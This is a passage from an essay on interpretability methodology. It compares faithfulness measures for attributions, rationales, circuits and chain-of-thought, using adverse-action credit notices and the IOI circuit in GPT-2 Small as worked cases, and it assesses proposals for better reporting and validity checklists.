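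Shanklin and colleagues think measures of attributions and rationales disagree mainly because the shared requirement is incomplete. If they are right, a low correlation between comprehensiveness and sufficiency is no reason to distrust either measure, and looking for the single most accurate measure is a mistake.

### Eight measures in one form

Their evidence is a general formula, which they call the faithfulness functional:

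faithfulness = aggregate, over comparisons x′, of assessment[s(x), s(x′)]

The comparisons are altered versions of the input x. The assessment defines which model response counts as support for the explanation, and the aggregation combines the assessments into one number. The table shows five of the eight measures they rewrote this way.

| Measure | Comparisons | Assessment | Aggregation |
|---|---|---|---|
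| Comprehensiveness | the input without the rationale | how far the score falls | mean |
| AOPC | the input with its top part altered, then its top two, and so on | how far the score falls | mean |
| Sufficiency | the rationale alone | how well the score holds up | mean |
| Infidelity | the input after random changes | how closely the attribution predicts the fall | mean |
| Faithfulness correlation | the input without random sets of parts | the fall, paired with the set's total attribution | correlation |

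The other three restore the most important parts to a blurred picture, or add noise to the most or the least important features. Each rewritten measure ranks any two explanations in the same order as the original.

The form makes differences between measures easy to find. Comprehensiveness and AOPC have the same assessment and differ only in their comparisons, so a developer choosing between them needs to consider only the comparisons.

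### Reasons for refusing credit

In the United States, a lender that turns down an applicant must send a notice stating the "principal reasons". Official guidance says these reasons must accurately describe the factors the lender actually considered or scored. The law therefore requires a kind of faithfulness but does not specify a formula for measuring it.

Shanklin and colleagues examine a procedure that researchers at the bank Wells Fargo proposed for models that make such decisions. The procedure groups the model's inputs into factors, such as credit history, and compares the applicant with a reference applicant whom the model would approve. It then divides the difference between the two applicants' scores among the factors using Shapley values, as CC-SHAP does. The notice names the factors with the largest shares. This is equivalent to choosing the notice that scores best on a variant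 of faithfulness correlation whose comparisons replace some of the applicant's factors with the reference applicant's. The question is whether the setting justifies those comparisons.

One choice is the reference applicant. A notice should explain why the lender refused an application instead of approving it, and Congress also wanted notices to show people where they fell short. A reference just above the line for approval suits both purposes. The bank's illustration used a much stronger one, with a favorable 75th-percentile value on every input. An applicant might then read that her income counted against her, although the model regularly approves people with that income. One example in the official guidance compares applicants with those at or slightly above the passing score, which supports Shanklin and colleagues' view. Another uses the average of all applicants, so the rules permit their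 choice but don't require it.

The other choice is how to treat factors that act together. In their example, the score is the log-odds of default, so higher is worse. A short credit history and high utilization (using much of one's available credit) add 4 to the score only when both are present.

| Factor | Shapley share | Fall in the score if only this factor improves |
|---|---|---|
| Short credit history | 2 | 4 |
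| High utilization | 2 | 4 |
| Delinquency | 3 | 3 |
| Recent credit inquiries | 2.5 | 2.5 |

A notice with room for two reasons would name delinquency and inquiries. The applicant would gain more from fixing her utilization than from fixing either of these, but the notice would give her no reason to check whether her utilization was reported correctly. Choosing reasons by comprehensiveness would produce a different notice, naming delinquency and one of the two interacting factors, because improving that pair lowers the score by 7 instead of 5.5.

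Ranking factors by their individual effects also has a problem, because it can miss a penalty when either of two factors is enough to cause it. Suppose the model adds 4 if either the history is short or the utilization is high, and this applicant has both. Improving only one changes nothing, so neither gets any credit for the penalty. Shapley values would again give each a share of 2.

Shanklin and colleagues conclude that the setting supports a reference near the approval line but doesn't settle how to treat interactions. They leave the assessment and the aggregation for later work. This result is modest even though researchers can consult a statute, official guidance and a legislative history for this use of explanations, while someone studying GPT-2 has only the purpose of the study as a guide.

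### Does a common form show a common concept?

Writing eight measures in one form is weak evidence that they share a concept, because the form also fits measures that nobody would call faithfulness. Shanklin and colleagues set four conditions for using the form. The comparisons can't depend on the model's responses, the assessment may use the model only through its scores on the original and altered inputs, the aggregation may use only the assessments, and the explanation must be used somewhere. The model's score on the original input minus the number of words in the rationale meets all four conditions. But that score is the same for every explanation of a given output, so this measure ranks those explanations only by brevity.

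They could correctly reply that they began with measures whose developers meant them to test faithfulness or something close to it. But then the common concept comes from how they chose the eight measures.

The condition on the assessment also excludes some measures in advance. They observe that all eight measures determine accuracy from the model's scores on different inputs, and take this as a sign of a shared standard. But the form can't express a measure based on the model's internals, which is what someone would propose if they thought a faithful explanation must follow the internal computation.

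Their case against measurement error has a similar weakness. They argue that since the form reproduces each measure exactly, the measures must differ in what they define, not in how well they compute it. But every formula measures its own output perfectly. A thermometer in direct sunlight is a poor guide to air temperature, even though we can describe exactly what it registers. Tomsett and colleagues' two versions of AOPC agreed only moderately because of the color of the altered pixels, which few users of AOPC care about. Shanklin and colleagues do allow that choices about replacement values may sometimes count as measurement error.

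Their best argument, which doesn't depend on the formula, is that only a definite claim can be accurate, and a highlighted word isn't a definite claim until someone decides how to read it. This explains why cue A could be the better rationale by sufficiency and cue C by comprehensiveness without either measure being wrong.

### Circuits and written reasoning

Shanklin and colleagues limit their conclusion to attributions and rationales. To cover circuits, the form would need another part for interventions inside the model. Much of the disagreement over circuit scores would then fit into the form. The replacement activations would go under comparisons, the choice between logit difference and KL divergence under assessment, and the choice of whether to average before or after dividing under aggregation. A purpose can justify some of these choices. For example, someone who wants to disable a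 behavior has a reason to use a test that detects backup heads.

But circuit researchers also hold rival concepts. Lange requires a faithful explanation to match the model's mechanism, while others require only that it preserve performance. Shanklin and colleagues give a very similar example of a conflict between concepts. No choice of comparisons among inputs would resolve this disagreement.

Unlike a highlighted word, written reasoning makes claims in sentences, but "the platypus is an exception" is a claim about animals and doesn't state what led the model to answer B. The dispute over unmentioned hints is partly about whether a chain of thought should be read as listing every important influence, and the purpose can help settle that. The form would also need changing, because it holds the explanation fixed while the input varies, whereas a model that receives a hint writes a new explanation.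 Some of the disagreement is measurement error, as when a phrase search misses an acknowledgment of the hint.

### One benchmark for everyone

The obvious objection to letting definitions vary by use is that no two papers would report comparable numbers. A benchmark such as *MIB* avoids this by scoring all search programs on the same tasks with the same formulas. This is a good argument for standardizing among people who build search programs, because even an imperfect common score shows whether a new program beats an old one by that measure.

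A standard is riskier when people use it to draw conclusions about models. *Representational Simplicity and Circuit Size Dissociate in a Threshold-Dependent Way* (2026) compared the IOI circuits of two models, one trained normally and one trained adversarially, meaning with inputs designed to mislead it. The table gives the number of edges in the smallest tested circuit that reached each level of faithfulness.

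| Faithfulness required | Ordinary training | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 512 | 1,000 |
| 80% | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 85% | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 90% | 4,000 | 1,000 |
| 95% | 16,000 | 2,000 |

If the standard required 70 percent, we would conclude that ordinary training gives the simpler circuit, but at 90 percent we would conclude the opposite. Using the area under the whole curve avoids choosing a cutoff, but it favors ordinary training (0.87 against 0.60) because it also counts small circuits that reproduce the behavior badly. The paper argues that nothing below 85 percent should be called a circuit, which is reasonable but is still a choice. Printing all five rows takes very little space and lets readers apply their own cutoff.

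### A name for each measure

Separate names would stop readers from comparing numbers that measure different things. The published IOI circuit has a faithfulness of 87 percent by one formula and 0.956 by another, and nobody would mistake the second for an improvement if the scores had different names. But names change meaning over time, and "mechanistic faithfulness" already has two meanings.

"Mechanistic" itself shows how quickly this can happen. According to Saphra and Wiegreffe (2024), in *Mechanistic?*, Chris Olah coined "mechanistic interpretability" to distinguish the study of circuits from maps of important pixels, and first used it publicly in 2020. They found four meanings in use by 2024:

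- research that identifies causal mechanisms inside a model
- any research that describes a model's internals
- any research by a particular community, which grew out of AI safety
- any interpretability research at all

A paper can thus be called "mechanistic" because of who wrote it. Saphra and Wiegreffe trace the drift partly to early definitions, which described the work as reverse engineering a network but didn't specify which methods qualified. The rest came from social and financial incentives, as researchers from the older field of language-model interpretability adopted a label that had become popular. Some researchers now want to reserve the term for complete causal paths from input to output. That would exclude most of the early work that made the term popular, including the work on pairs of attention heads that continue "A B … A" with B.

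A name that describes the procedure, such as "recovered logit difference under mean ablation", is less likely to change in meaning. But it is too long to repeat throughout a paper, and it doesn't convey why the number matters.

### Definitions that people can check

*Your Causal Variables Are Irreducibly Subjective*, a blog post, argues that no formula can remove the need for human judgment. Causal methods can estimate the effect of one variable on another only after someone has defined the variables. In the post's example, taken from the epidemiologist Miguel Hernán, we can't ask whether obesity causes death until we say how we would change a person's weight, because different ways of changing it may have different effects. Similarly, to claim that an attention head "causes the model to be truthful", we have to say both how we would change the head and what we mean by "truthful".

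The post recommends defining each variable in plain language, having a language model apply the definition, and having people check samples of the results. Researchers should then publish the labeling procedure as well as their code. This would help with questions such as whether a chain of thought acknowledges a hint. Anyone who doubted Young's figures of 97.3 or 53.9 percent could read the definition, label a hundred texts and see where the methods went wrong.

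It would help much less in judging whether the reasoning is faithful, because people who label texts can't see what the model computed. People still have to choose which question to ask, even though they can't always answer it by judgment alone.

Researchers can also avoid the dispute by judging methods on whether they help with a practical task, instead of asking what the words mean. Neel Nanda and colleagues defended this position in 2025. Joshi and colleagues reply that success on a test task is informative only if it rules out explanations that would work on that task but fail elsewhere. For example, autoencoder-based probes can do well on their training data and fail on other data. The reply is fair when someone plans to rely on a method in new conditions, but a team that needs a tool for one fixed task can test it on that task.

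### Do papers claim more than they tested?

Olteanu, Blodgett and colleagues (2025) argue in *Rigor in AI* that AI researchers think of rigor too narrowly, as the correct use of methods. They want papers to also state their constructs clearly and draw only conclusions that the findings support. They deliberately offer questions to ask about a paper instead of fixed criteria.

Joshi and colleagues tried to measure how often conclusions go further than the evidence. They collected 186 claims from 50 interpretability papers and rated the method behind each claim and the claim's wording on a ladder with three rungs. The lowest is association (a probe can predict the property), the next is intervention (changing this component changes the output), and the highest is counterfactual (on this very input, the output would have been different). In 53.5 percent of the claims, the wording was on a higher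 rung than the method. Most were one rung too high, and 12.4 percent were two rungs too high.

Claude Opus 4.5 made the main ratings under human supervision, and seven language models, including Opus 4.5, then repeated them. The researchers had set a target of 0.6 in advance for Krippendorff's alpha, which was 0.66 for the method and 0.56 for the wording. The models rated between 34 and 66 percent of claims as overstated, and Opus 4.5 rated 41.9 percent that way when it repeated the task with a fixed prompt. Agreement among models with similar training is evidence of reliability more than of validity.

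The result depends heavily on what ordinary words mean. The coding rules put "encodes", "represents" and "the circuit" on the highest rung, even when the paper being coded included hedges. Dropping the cases that rested only on such conventional wording lowered the figure to 47.0 percent. The audit paper's own checklist for authors gives "X encodes Y" as an example of a claim that needs only evidence of association. So the audit shows that a reader often can't tell from the wording how strong a claim is. It doesn't show that half of interpretability findings are wrong, and Joshi and colleagues warn against reading it that way.

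### What would have changed in the IOI claim?

In 2022, Wang and colleagues reported a circuit of 26 attention heads, 1.1 percent of the model, that "completes the bulk of this task". We can compare the proposed remedies by how each would have affected that claim.

Sheng and Fu end their study of circuit extraction with a list of things to report. It includes what the graph contains, how the researchers selected its parts, what random baseline they used, and at what level they compare circuits. Applied to the IOI circuit, the list would have brought out several facts that are in the paper but easy to miss:

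- The 1.1 percent counts every pair of a head and a token position. As a share of heads, the circuit is 18 percent of the model.
- The researchers never ablated the MLP blocks when they tested the circuit. Without the MLP blocks after the first layer, the model can't do the task at all.
- Eight of the 26 heads are backup name movers. They are the eight with the largest direct effect after the removal of the regular name movers, and a different cutoff would have given a circuit of a different size.
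- The baseline was a simpler circuit made from the same kinds of head, which is a different test from comparing the circuit with 26 heads chosen at random.

The claim might then have read like this:

> On sentences from 15 templates, 26 selected attention heads and all the MLP blocks keep 87 percent of GPT-2 Small's average logit difference. In this test, every other head's activation is replaced with its average on sentences with three unrelated names.

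This is harder to remember, but a reader could tell from it that the result is about choosing between names and doesn't cover the whole computation. It would have required no new experiments apart from a random baseline.

The Mechanistic Validity project asks for much more. *The Five Validity Types* lists 27 criteria, which cover the construct, the measurements, the causal evidence, how far the result generalizes, and the story that researchers tell about it. It objects to the phrase "the IOI circuit" because the phrase uses one name for a behavior and for a set of components that one method found. *Construct Validity* asks researchers to state in advance what result would refute their claim, for example a faithfulness below 0.50 on paraphrased prompts under resampling ablation. It also proposes a test of whether a circuit is specific to its task:

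selectivity = (faithfulness on its own task − faithfulness on a related task) / faithfulness on its own task

If the IOI circuit scored 0.87 on its own task and 0.60 on subject-verb agreement, its selectivity would be 0.31, which the project rates as moderate. A value near zero would suggest that the 26 heads do something general that many tasks need. Such a result would change the conclusion about the circuit, whereas better reporting mostly changes the wording.

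*Case Study*, from the same project, rates the IOI claim "causally suggestive". The circuit passes on necessity and sufficiency, at least under mean ablation. *Case Study* fairly marks the claim down because the IOI paper doesn't test whether removing the circuit harms other tasks, gives no margin of error for the 87 percent, and doesn't rule out other circuits.

However, the evaluation makes the kind of mistakes the project is meant to prevent. It treats the 87 percent as the drop in logit difference when the circuit is removed. In Wang and colleagues' paper, it is the amount that remains when they ablate the heads outside the circuit. *Case Study* also puts the effect of removing a single name mover at about 1.2 points of logit difference, but Wang and colleagues found that removing all the name movers lowered it by only 5 percent, or about 0.18. The project also changes the meaning of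 "minimality". Wang and colleagues count a head as necessary if it matters after some other heads are removed, while the project requires it to matter when it is the only one removed, so the backup heads pass the original test but would probably fail the project's.

A long list of criteria therefore needs the same care with definitions as the papers it judges. It can also miss good evidence. Wang and colleagues reasoned that if the model works by detecting the repeated name, then repeating the other name as well should confuse it:

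> Tom and Anna reached the station. Anna was tired. Tom handed the ticket to

On sentences like this, the model gave the wrong name a higher probability than the right one 23.4 percent of the time, up from 0.7 percent. When the extra sentence repeated "Tom" instead, the figure was 0.4 percent, so the extra sentence alone was not the cause. *Case Study* doesn't mention this experiment, although the experiment tests a prediction without ablating any part of the model. The result supports the claim that GPT-2 Small relies on detecting repeated names. It provides little evidence about whether these 26 heads do the detecting, and Wang and colleagues acknowledge that someone could have thought of such sentences without knowing the circuit. If the paper had stated the two claims separately, each with its own evidence, a reader could have accepted the one about repeated names and withheld judgment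 on the one about the heads.
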